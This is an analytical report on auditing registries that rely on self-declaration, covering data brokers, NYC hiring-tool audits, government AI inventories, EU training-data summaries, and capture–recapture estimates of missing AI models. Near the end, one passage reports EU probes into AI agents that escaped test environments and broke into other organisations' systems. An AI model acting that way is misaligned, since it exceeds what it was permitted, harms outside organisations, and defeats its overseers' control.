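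California's own registry gives a rough idea of how many brokers were late. The deadline was 31 January, but the registry grew by nearly 100 registrations between early April and 20 June 2025, when it reached 522. If all the new entries came from companies that should have met the deadline, the April registry had at most about 81 per cent of the entries it should have had. Some of the newcomers may have filed only out of caution, so the effect of lateness could be smaller. By August 2026 the registry had more than 600 brokers, according to National Law Review's *A Handful of Opt-Outs and a Six-Figure Fine*.

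### What enforcement in California added

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) was already looking for unregistered brokers when the comparison came out. It had announced a sweep in late 2024, and by February 2025 it had taken action against six brokers (CPPA, 2025). The sixth was National Public Data, a Florida company that was in the news in 2024 for a breach that reportedly exposed 2.9 billion records. The agency sought to fine it $46,000.

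Loeb & Loeb's *CPPA Acts to Enforce Against Data Brokers' Failure to Register* (2026) counts nine actions for failure to register between October 2024 and January 2026. In November 2025, the CPPA, now known as CalPrivacy, set up a "strike force" to monitor data brokers. Three more cases followed in August and September 2026. LocateSmarter agreed to pay $116,490 for failing to register and for breaking California's general privacy law. Cybba and SalesIntel paid $52,400 and $36,400 for registering late.

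California fines unregistered data brokers $200 a day from 1 February until they register, and good faith is no defence, according to JD Supra's *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown*. If SalesIntel's fine consisted only of this daily amount, the company was 182 days late. SalesIntel was not obscure, since it offers customers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers (CalPrivacy, 2026). Vermont charges only $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year, so a broker there reaches the maximum after 200 days, and registering later that year does not reduce its fine.

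Some of the companies may have believed that the law did not cover them. JD Supra describes the Datamasters case as a warning to firms that sell national datasets and say they screen out Californians. The agency compares such claims with the company's website, products and suppliers. Another case involved S&P Global, so even a very large listed company with a legal department can fail to register.

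A dozen cases cannot show how many of the 291 absent groups should have registered. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* page lists the companies that the board has ruled against, with the date and the law concerned. It does not list companies that the agency investigated and found exempt. If the agency published both, outsiders could work out what share of the absences it investigated were breaches, and cautiously apply that share to the rest.

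Anyone counting rows on that page would also have to separate failures to register from errors in entries. Mondaq's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* reports that the agency fined WINR Data, Clarivate and Decision Resources in June 2026 for mistakes in their entries, although all three had registered on time and corrected the mistakes themselves. The page labels those cases with the same law, the Delete Act, as the failures to register.

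Proposed audits of data brokers will probably do little to make the broker register more complete. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* describes rules that the agency proposed in November 2026, which would require independent audits every three years. Auditors would test how brokers delete personal data on request, and could not rely mainly on what managers tell them. The requirement would apply to every company that meets the definition of a broker, registered or not, but a company that denies being a broker is unlikely to hire an auditor.

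### Hiring algorithms and null compliance

New York City's Local Law 144 depends on self-declaration, as these registries do, though it does not create a registry. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to commission a yearly audit of the tool for race and gender bias. They must publish the results on their own websites and tell applicants that they use the tool. The city does not collect the audits in one place, so there is no central list to check for missing ones.

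Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search for these disclosures. The researchers started with employers that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, added the top 100 internship providers along with employers they already knew had published an audit, and removed businesses far from the city. They drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, spending up to half an hour per employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

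They confirmed audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they confirmed audit reports from 14 (about 5 per cent) and notices from 12 (about 4 per cent). Only 11 employers had published both.

It would be easy to conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, but the researchers explain why nobody could know that. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

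- the employer uses no such tool;
- it uses one but has not heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- it accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor;
- it has had the audit done and keeps the results to itself;
- it notifies applicants by email or post;
- it has published the documents where the students did not find them.

Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer in the first group, which has done nothing wrong, from one in the fifth, which has knowingly broken the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". The term describes what the public knows about an employer and does not mean that the employer has partly complied.

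The law's definition of a hiring tool makes the problem worse. It covers software only if an employer relies solely on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software with the same settings, and only the one that gave the score more weight would have to publish an audit. To tell whether a company had to publish one, an outsider would have to know how its managers make decisions.

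Asking the employers directly helped a little. Consumer Reports sent two rounds of emails on the researchers' behalf, and 26 employers answered, 23 of whom said that the law did not apply to them. The replies also produced two audit reports that the students had missed, so some of the apparent non-disclosure was due to the search. One employer wrote that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of the law, so it had avoided the requirement rather than failed to report.

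The published audits may also differ from the unpublished ones. Regulators often see possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that line. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This evidence of selective publication is indirect, but employers do have a reason to withhold an unfavourable audit. The researchers calculate that the fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

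### The audit of the city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

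The most useful figures come from two reviews of the same 32 companies. The city found one problem and the state's auditors found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company. If all 17 were real breaches, the city caught about 6 per cent of them. The number of omissions a regulator reports therefore depends heavily on how well it looks. The 17 problems do not give a rate of non-compliance for the city's employers, because 32 companies are a small group and one company can have several problems.

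The department had mainly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls to see how complaints were handled, and 75 per cent were misdirected. Better call handling would have had a limited effect, because applicants who never learn that software rejected them don't know to complain. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble identifying breaches, particularly when employers disclosed nothing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

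### Governments' lists of their own algorithms

Governments' lists of the algorithms they use have been hard to check, even though they should be easier to compile than registers that rely on companies to report. The organisations that have to report are known, belong to the same government, and have less reason than a company to protect trade secrets.

US federal agencies have to compile inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Five agencies had provided comprehensive information on every use they reported, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds* reports that 13 agencies had left out required information, such as a contact person or whether a use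 should stay out of the public version. It also reports that for 151 of the 1,241 uses listed, or 12 per cent, the description of the project's stage did not follow the template.

"Incomplete" in these findings refers to blank or badly filled fields in existing entries, not to uses of AI that an agency never listed, so the result does not show that 15 of 20 agencies had hidden some of their AI. GAO did find two inventories that included uses the agencies later decided were not AI.

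The federal lists also have a large gap in scope, because the Department of Defense does not have to submit an inventory. When GAO selected 12 agencies for a later report on generative AI, it therefore had inventories from only 11.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use and why they use them. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it compulsory for all departments on 6 February 2024. A government policy paper on its scope allows for information too sensitive to publish, so some gaps are lawful.

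Few bodies published anything while the standard was voluntary. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them published in the preceding 12 months, which leaves six from the first two and a half years. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports 125 records by April 2026. The highest count so far is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus*.

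The British government has come close to claiming that part of this list is complete. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* states that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all in-scope tools "currently identified" as of March 2025, and that this gives "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services. The picture is full only if departments had identified every tool. If they were using 150 such tools in March 2025 but had identified 100, they could publish records for all 100 and still cover only 67 per cent. The claim also leaves out tools that departments adopted after March 2025, and the many arm's-length public bodies. The Government Digital Service has been running support sessions to help those bodies map their own tools, which suggests that some of them do not have a full list.

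New York City's government has had the same difficulty with its own software. In 2026 state auditors raised concerns about the city's reliance on agencies to report which AI tools they use, City & State (2026) reported. A city spokesman replied that the city's latest annual report documented a record number of tools. More tools are now documented, but the increase could just as well mean that earlier reports had missed many.

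An Australian study came closer to a test of completeness. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) summarises research into the statements on AI use that federal agencies have had to publish since February 2025. The government considered 92 agencies to be bound by the policy and compliant. The researchers identified 30 more government bodies that might be covered and for which they could find no statement. If the policy covers all 30 and none has published a statement, the coverage rate is 92 out of 122, or 75 per cent. Some of the 30 may well have published statements that the researchers missed, since the researchers' main complaint is that the statements are hard to find.

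### What carries over to AI developers

These percentages can't be applied to New York's list of large frontier developers, because that list may need no more than a dozen or two entries, while California's registry has hundreds. If one of ten companies required to register does not, coverage falls from 100 to 90 per cent, so one legal department's decision matters more than any average from another industry.

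A registry with so few members is easier to check. An unregistered data broker can go unnoticed among hundreds of similar firms, and National Public Data was not widely known until its breach. The companies that train the largest models are watched much more closely. A small office could also write to every company that might belong on the registry, which California's agency would find much harder to do with data brokers.

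Developers are also less likely than data brokers to come under the law without realising it. According to Mondaq's article on California's deletion system, the companies most likely to overlook their duties do not think of data brokerage as their main business. A company can start selling customer data as a sideline, but it would almost certainly know if it had spent months training a model with 10^26 operations. It may still overlook the filing, as the case of S&P Global suggests.

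Null compliance will probably be common for companies near a threshold. Suppose a listed company with revenue of $3 billion sells a language model in New York, has never published its training compute, and is not on the state's list in February 2027. Its revenue and its New York customers are public, so only its compute is uncertain. The model may have used far fewer than 10^26 operations, the company may have made a low estimate, or it may have filed late or not at all. Outsiders could not tell which of these had happened. In the EU, exemptions and transitional rules add more innocent reasons why a company might be missing.

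A regulator can settle such cases if it has the power to request information from companies. According to Wright and colleagues, Local Law 144 gave New York City's department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The European AI Office can send providers formal requests for information, but it still needs a reason to pick a particular company.

The first edition of any AI registry will probably be incomplete. California's list was still growing quickly months after the deadline, and Britain's did not pass 100 records until it had been mandatory for two years. A developer's absence from New York's list in January 2027 will therefore mean less than its absence that summer. If either regulator announces that every developer it has identified is on its list, a useful question would be how it identified them.

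Undeclared training runs are harder to find than undeclared developers. A data broker has to advertise to sell, so even an unregistered one usually has a website describing its business. A training run has no customers while it is going on, and a company may never announce a model that it abandons or keeps for its own staff. In this respect runs are more like hiring software, which employers use out of public view. Outside researchers learned least about the cases they could not see when they studied hiring software. The published bias audits are also a reason not to assume that undeclared runs resemble declared ones.

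## Comparing a registry with independent lists

The easiest way to look for omissions is to take a list compiled without using the registry and check whether each name on it appears in the registry. Such a list might be a research group's database of AI models, a ranking of models by test score, or a file of news reports. If the registry is public, anyone can make the comparison. If it isn't, as with the notifications the European Commission receives, only the regulator can.

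### How the comparison works

Suppose a researcher wants to check New York's list in February 2027, a month after the first deadline. She first turns the law into tests she can settle with evidence, which cover a company's training compute, its group's revenue in 2026 and its business in the state. Revenue and in-state sales are usually easy to establish, but compute is not, so she has to decide in advance what evidence of it she will accept.

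Next she compiles a list of candidates, which should include more companies than she expects to find on the registry. She will never look up a company she leaves out at this stage, but if she includes one by mistake, she only has to write one unnecessary letter. Her sources also have to be independent of the registry. A news article that names the companies on the state's registry is no use, because it would have the same gaps.

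She then looks for each candidate in the registry. The main difficulty is that a developer may be registered under any of several names. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, Google sells them, and Alphabet owns both, so any of those three names might be on the form. New York asks developers for every name under which they do business, which will help if the state publishes those names. The privacy groups that compared state lists of data brokers first sorted the entries into groups of companies.

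Models are harder to match than companies because developers release so many versions. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) goes through each field in the EU's template for describing training data. The template includes four details that would help with matching: the provider's name, each model's exact version name, any other model it builds on, and the date it entered the EU market. A registry that collected the same details would be much easier to check.

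If a candidate has no match, the researcher writes to the company to ask whether it filed under another name and, if it didn't file at all, why it thinks the law doesn't apply. A private researcher may get few answers. When Consumer Reports wrote to New York employers about their hiring software, only 26 replied.

Finally, she classifies each unmatched company as an omission, as exempt, or as a missed match, meaning that the company was on the registry all along. Some cases will stay unresolved, and she should report them separately. Suppose she began with 20 candidates and found 12 on the registry. Of the other eight, one had filed under its parent's name, three were exempt, two admitted that they should have filed, and two did not reply. Among her candidates, the registry then includes 13 companies that belong on it and is missing two to four, so its coverage rate is between 76 per cent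 (13 of 17) and 87 per cent (13 of 15).

That range applies only to the companies she thought of. A developer on neither list would lower the true rate without affecting her calculation. If the registry contains a company that wasn't among her candidates, her own list had gaps, and there may be other developers missing from both lists.

### The search for missing training summaries

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a registry of AI developers yet. The closest test is a search for missing documents under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, all providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. This requirement covers many more models than the duty to notify, which normally starts at 10^25 FLOP. Maynard, who compiled the summaries he found into the dataset *EU AI Act*, notes that each provider posts its summary on its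 own website and that there is no single registry of them. Anyone looking for gaps therefore has to compile two lists, one of the summaries that exist and one of the models that should have them.

The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for another year, and for months the largest companies published very little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models had no meaningful summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reviewed five summaries, several from open-source developers, and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, made the same complaint about major providers in an academic paper.

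The lab had found more summaries by the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 models lacked one. Companies had presumably waited to publish until the Commission got its powers, although the lab had also had more time to search.

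Dividing 39 by 59 gives 66 per cent, but this is only an estimate of the coverage rate, because the 59 includes 20 models that the lab judged should have had a summary and did not. The lab says the figure of 20 comes from a "preliminary analysis" that left out models whose deadline is in 2027, but it does not explain in its post how it chose the models it expected to find. Its methodology is much more detailed about a different task, grading the summaries, for which it sets 242 questions.

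The figure of 39 is also uncertain, because the summaries were hard to find. The lab's researchers had expected simple searches to be enough, but they found some of Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. A check like this one counts a published summary as missing if nobody can find it. It may be fair to criticize the provider for making the summary hard to find, but not for failing to publish it.

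### Which models should have had a summary

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries found and 46 missing, so the share found had fallen from 66 to 63 per cent. This doesn't mean that companies were complying less. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, but by December it also had summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The list had grown partly because developers had released new models. But more than 20 of the 46 models without summaries were already on the market in August, so the lab must also have added some older ones.

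The lab names every model, so it is possible to see where the gaps are. The table shows some of the larger providers.

| Provider | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 |
| IBM | 0 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |

Google looks much worse than Microsoft here, but part of the difference may come from how they write the documents. The lab complained in August that Google published one summary for a broad family of models, while Anthropic wrote separate ones, so two summaries from Google might cover more models than two from Anthropic.

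Anthropic's six models without a summary have version numbers from 4.1 to 4.6, while its numbered models with a summary start at 4.7. The company seems to have begun publishing summaries for new models without going back to the older ones. If so, the regulator could probably get the missing summaries by sending one letter.

The share also depends on whether one counts models or providers. The 80 summaries come from 28 providers, and the 46 missing ones belong to 13. Nine of those 13 have published a summary for at least one other model, while the lab could find none from the other four (IBM, Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow). So 28 of the 32 providers on the lab's two lists, or 88 per cent, have published at least one summary. On this evidence, a New York-style list of developers would look nearly complete even though a list of models would show many gaps.

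Several of the 46 might not be omissions. For example, the lab found a summary for the Luna version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 but not for the Sol or Terra versions. If the three share a pre-training run, the Commission counts them as one model, and Luna's summary may be enough. The lab accepts this possibility but plans to treat such versions as separate models in future, on the grounds that both Luna and Sol pose systemic risks. That reason doesn't fit the Commission's rule very well, because the rule depends on where a version came from, not how risky it is. The lab has a stronger argument when it complains that summaries often don't name all the versions they cover, so outsiders can't match summaries to versions.

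Claude Opus 4.1 is doubtful for another reason: its summary may not be due until August 2027. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty began, as an update to a model it had launched that May. If the two models share a pre-training run, they count as one model that was on the market before the duty began, and the later deadline applies.

Other models may be too small to reach the Commission's mark of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. A model must also be able to generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, which carries the Commission's announcement. The full guidelines also cover models that turn text into images or video. One of the 46 models is Almawave's Velvet 2B 1.5, whose name suggests 2 billion parameters. With the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, a model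 of that size passes 10^23 FLOP only after more than 8 trillion tokens:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^9) ≈ 8.3 × 10^12 tokens

Almawave may have used that many, but it gives no compute figure for any of its models. Google's robotics models may not be general-purpose in the Commission's sense, because they mainly move robot arms.

The number of summaries found also has errors. It includes summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, models that Microsoft released in 2023. Models that old don't need a summary before August 2027, so these two summaries don't belong in the numerator of a coverage rate for 2026. If ten of the 80 summaries were early or voluntary in this way, the share would fall from 63 to 60 per cent.

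These corrections could change the result substantially. Thirty-six of the 46 missing models come from providers that have published at least one summary. If existing summaries or the transitional rules covered all 36, only ten models would still be missing, and the share would rise to 89 per cent. That is a generous estimate, because all 36 are unlikely to be covered.

The lab's lists also leave out plausible candidates that would lower the share. In August the lab mentioned Moonshot's Kimi K3, which press reports compared to the larger American models, and named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei among the Chinese companies with recent releases. None of these five companies had a model on either of the lab's lists in December. They may not have placed any on the EU market, or the lab may not have assessed them yet.

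The exercise was still worth doing because it produced a list of 46 models and 13 providers that anyone can now ask about, which is more than the Commission has published. The lab's share (66 per cent in August and 63 per cent in December), however, is a rough estimate of how many models have the summary they need, and it may be too high or too low.

### The AI Office's requests for information

Unlike a university laboratory, the AI Office can require companies to answer its questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with companies as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office first used those powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies.

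Published accounts disagree about when the Commission first used its new powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives 24 August, and an article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirming that the Commission had used the powers for the first time "this week". The later date may come from a message about enforcement that Virkkunen posted on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August (Boursorama, 2026).

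The accounts also differ on who received the requests. According to Mondaq's article, the 30-odd companies had published no training summary and had not taken part in informal talks, while other companies received separate requests about safety. Euractiv also links the figure to copyright alone. The Commission's statements suggest a broader group. A spokesman described requests about safety, security and training to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). On 1 September another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the requests dealt with safety and copyright.

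Virkkunen gave the breakdown in October, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. About ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 about copyright and training data. Together they make up roughly the 30 that the spokesmen had mentioned.

Some of the 20 companies in the copyright group may have published a summary and still received a letter. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Companies that received no letter had not necessarily complied, because the Commission left out some providers it was already in close contact with.

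It is a coincidence that the Commission wrote to 20 companies and the lab thought 20 models were missing a summary in August. The lab counts models rather than companies, and one company can account for many models, as Google does on the lab's December list. The Commission hasn't published the recipients' names, although Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the lab's candidates the Commission wrote to, or whether it wrote to companies that the lab had overlooked.

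Little is known about the replies. On 9 November Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the initial request and that the AI Office was analysing their replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She was talking about the questions on outside testing and monitoring, which went to the largest companies. The Commission does not seem to have reported how many of the companies in the copyright group answered, how many then published a summary, or how many showed that they didn't need one. Those numbers would show how many of the companies it suspected had failed to publish a required summary.

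A company that ignores a first request can expect a second, and after that it risks a fine, according to Euractiv. This should be enough to get a reply from most companies. The reply may still be false, but the same fines, of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, also apply to false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's article.

Later reporting on the EU's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic is about AI agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, not about the missing training summaries. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had sent both companies further questions about these incidents. In December the Commission was still assessing their replies, a spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

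Independent evidence can expose gaps in what companies declare. Providers have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen said they had sent reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that some companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. In that case, a company's declarations can be honest and still leave things out, and a regulator that reads only declarations will miss them.

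### Epoch AI's database and the problem of compute

The lab's list has no compute figures, which seriously limits its use for checking a registry based on a compute threshold. The obvious independent list to use instead is the public database of Epoch AI, the research group whose count of models above 10^23 FLOP was cited earlier. Its staff find models through public material such as technical papers, company announcements and benchmark results, and record an estimate of training compute where they can make one.

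The quality of those estimates depends on what the developer has published. Anyone can estimate training compute fairly well from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. For many open models, whose weights anyone can download, at least the parameter count is public. Developers of closed models often publish none of these figures, so outsiders have to infer compute from indirect signs such as the model's test scores or the chips the company is known to have.

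Epoch AI listed the models that were certainly or possibly above 10^23 FLOP, but for well over a third of them, it could not establish that the model had exceeded that threshold.

For the registries, the counts that would matter most are of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for notification, and more than 10^26 FLOP, New York's threshold. A checker has to treat these totals with care because the leading American developers keep the details of their largest models secret. The whole list may have only a dozen or two entries, so a few uncertain models can change the total considerably.

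An outsider's estimate for a closed model can be uncertain and still show whether the model is above the threshold. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, it is good enough when it is more than three times the threshold or less than a third of it.

| Best estimate (FLOP) | Plausible range | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above New York's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | Uncertain | No |
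| 8 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |
| 4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

The estimate is decisive only if it is more than three times the threshold or less than a third of it. Models far above the threshold mostly come from companies everybody already expects to find on the registry. The doubtful cases are closer to the threshold, where an outside estimate can justify sending a letter but cannot prove an omission.

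The EU's training summaries do little to fill this gap. According to Maynard's *eu ai act training transparency*, they give the size of the training data in broad bands, without token counts. The template doesn't ask for a model's parameter count either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a summary on the lab's list, which is evidence that the model exists and that OpenAI accepts it is a general-purpose model. But the information the template requires isn't enough to calculate the model's training compute, so outsiders still have to rely on an estimate.

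The technical documentation that the European Commission can demand from providers is a better source. The Commission could check whether it had been notified of each model in Epoch AI's database that might be above 10^25 FLOP, and ask the provider for the documentation if it had not. If no notification was required, the company would only have to send a short reply with its own estimate. If the documentation showed that the provider should have notified the Commission, the Commission could designate the model. New York's office could make similar inquiries to companies near 10^26 operations.

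A database built from public material, such as Epoch AI's, can include a model only after someone has announced it, leaked it or noticed it in use, and better estimates would not change that. Checking a registry against Epoch AI's list is therefore good at finding companies that released a large model but forgot to register or read the law too narrowly. It will not find a training run that a company finished and kept secret.

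## Estimating how many entries appear on no list

The overlap between a registry and an independent list can be used to estimate how many models are on neither, though not to identify them. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture because biologists use it to count wild animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake.

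### From an overlap to a total

With a registry, the registered models are the marked fish and the independent list is the second catch. Let n1 be the number of registered models, n2 the number on the independent list, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If registered models are no more likely than unregistered ones to be on the independent list, the registry should contain the same share of that list as of all models:

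m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N

Rearranging this gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

If a hypothetical registry has 20 models, an independent list has 18, and 12 models are on both, the estimated total is 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30 models. The two lists together contain 26 different models (20 + 18 − 12), so about four are on neither. The registry covers about 67 per cent of the estimated total (20 out of 30).

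That is also the share of the independent list that is registered, 12 out of 18. Anyone who quotes such a share as the registry's coverage rate is therefore making the same assumption as the formula, perhaps without noticing.

The simple formula tends to give too high a total for small populations, and it gives no answer at all if the lists have no models in common. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman deals with both problems:

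N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In the example this is 21 × 19 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 29.7. The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) ÷ [(m + 1)² (m + 2)]

which comes to about 8.1. Its square root, the standard error, is about 2.8. Going two standard errors either side gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 24 to 35 models, but the lower end is impossible because 26 models are already known. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites an alternative for small populations by the statistician Mauricio Sadinle. With these numbers, his interval runs from about 27 to 45, so the coverage rate could be anywhere from 44 to 75 per cent.

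The interval is wide because the estimate depends on just 12 matches. With 11 matches the simple estimate would be 33, and with 13 it would be 28. If all the numbers were 100 times larger, the standard error would be about 1 per cent of the total, but there are not 3,000 models of this size to count.

### Censuses and disease registries

The US Census Bureau uses the same method to check its census. It surveys a sample of the population independently and matches the people it finds to the census case by case. This sorts people into those in the census only, the survey only, or both (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021). The Bureau has checked every census since 1980 this way (U.S. Census Bureau, *Post-Enumeration Surveys*).

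The survey estimated that the 2020 census count was 0.24 per cent below the true population, according to PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census*. But the census counted 2.79 per cent too few children under five and 2.63 per cent too many women aged 50 and over. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) warns that a census can get close to the right total because the people it wrongly counted offset the people it missed. Similarly, a registry with three omissions and three entries that don't belong would have the right number of entries.

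The figure for young children also shows a weakness of the method. A second Bureau estimate, based mainly on records of births, deaths and migration, put the shortfall at 5.4 per cent, almost twice as high. A likely reason is that some households leave a small child out of both the census form and the survey. An estimate from two lists will be too low if both lists tend to miss the same people.

Epidemiologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many patients a disease registry has missed. The closest parallel to an AI registry is probably the American registry for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells, because patients can add themselves to it. The registry also draws on the records of two government health programmes. Private insurers do not share their data with the federal agency that runs the registry (ATSDR, 2024). The registry can therefore easily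 miss privately insured patients who do not sign up.

Nelson, Topol and colleagues applied the method to this registry in *Evaluation of the Completeness of ALS Case Ascertainment*. The registry's three sources had found 15,927 patients in 2014. According to *Prevalence of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis in the United States*, the overlaps implied that the sources had missed another 12,578, which gives a total of 28,505 and a coverage rate of 56 per cent. That article applied the 2014 rate to the 17,800 patients found in 2017, which implies a total of about 31,800.

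Reusing an old coverage rate is risky because coverage can change. In 2018 the registry listed 21,655 patients, and a new estimate put the total at 29,824, so coverage had risen to 73 per cent. Applying the 2014 rate would have given a total of almost 39,000. A regulator should make a new estimate each year, especially while developers are still learning about the law.

### Applying the method to AI models

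The formula assumes that the population does not change between the two lists. But companies keep releasing large models, and an older model can cross a threshold through later training. If three of the 18 models on the independent list came out after the registry's cut-off date, they could not have been in the registry. Without them, the estimate is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25 models instead of 30. The checker should use the same date for both lists and leave out models whose filing deadline has not passed.

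Missed matches also push the estimate up. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* makes this point about a repeated survey in which people might give different identifying details each time. If a checker misses two models because they are registered under other names, the overlap falls from 12 to 10 and the estimate rises to 36.

Models that do not belong on the registry have the same effect. If four of the six unmatched models on the independent list were below the compute threshold, the estimate should be about 23. Outsiders often cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on, so this could easily be the largest error. It is best to investigate the unmatched models before using the formula.

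The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a model's chance of being on the other. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of how many cases doctors and laboratories in Belgium had reported, took its second list from microbiologists who were also legally required to report cases. The researchers warned that this probably made their estimate of the total too low, and so made the official list look too complete. New York's filings and the EU notifications are not independent either.

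A regulator can create this problem by accident. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied cases where one source refers people to another, as when a court sends drug users for treatment. They call these people "precaptured" because their presence on the second list gives no new information about the size of the population. If the regulator in the example writes to the six missing developers and three of them register, the registry grows to 23 and the overlap to 15. The estimate then falls from 30 to 27.6 even though the number of models has not changed, so the regulator should make its estimate before it sends the letters.

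Even with no referrals, some models are much easier to list than others. A famous model from a large company is likely to be on the registry, because the company has lawyers to handle registration, and on any independent list, because thousands of people write about it. An obscure model may well be on neither. Suppose there are 30 models, and 15 famous ones each have a 90 per cent chance of being on each list, while the other 15 have a 30 per cent chance. On average, each list will contain 18 models and 13.5 will be on both, so the estimate is 18 × 18 ÷ 13.5 = 24. This is six too low because the lists overlap more than they would if every model were equally likely to be listed.

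If there are also five secret models that have no chance of appearing on either list, the total is 35. The estimate is still 24, because the secret models do not affect any of the numbers in the formula.

Other lists of AI activity also depend on publicity. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, states that its counts reflect who publishes and cannot show how common such failures are. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site.

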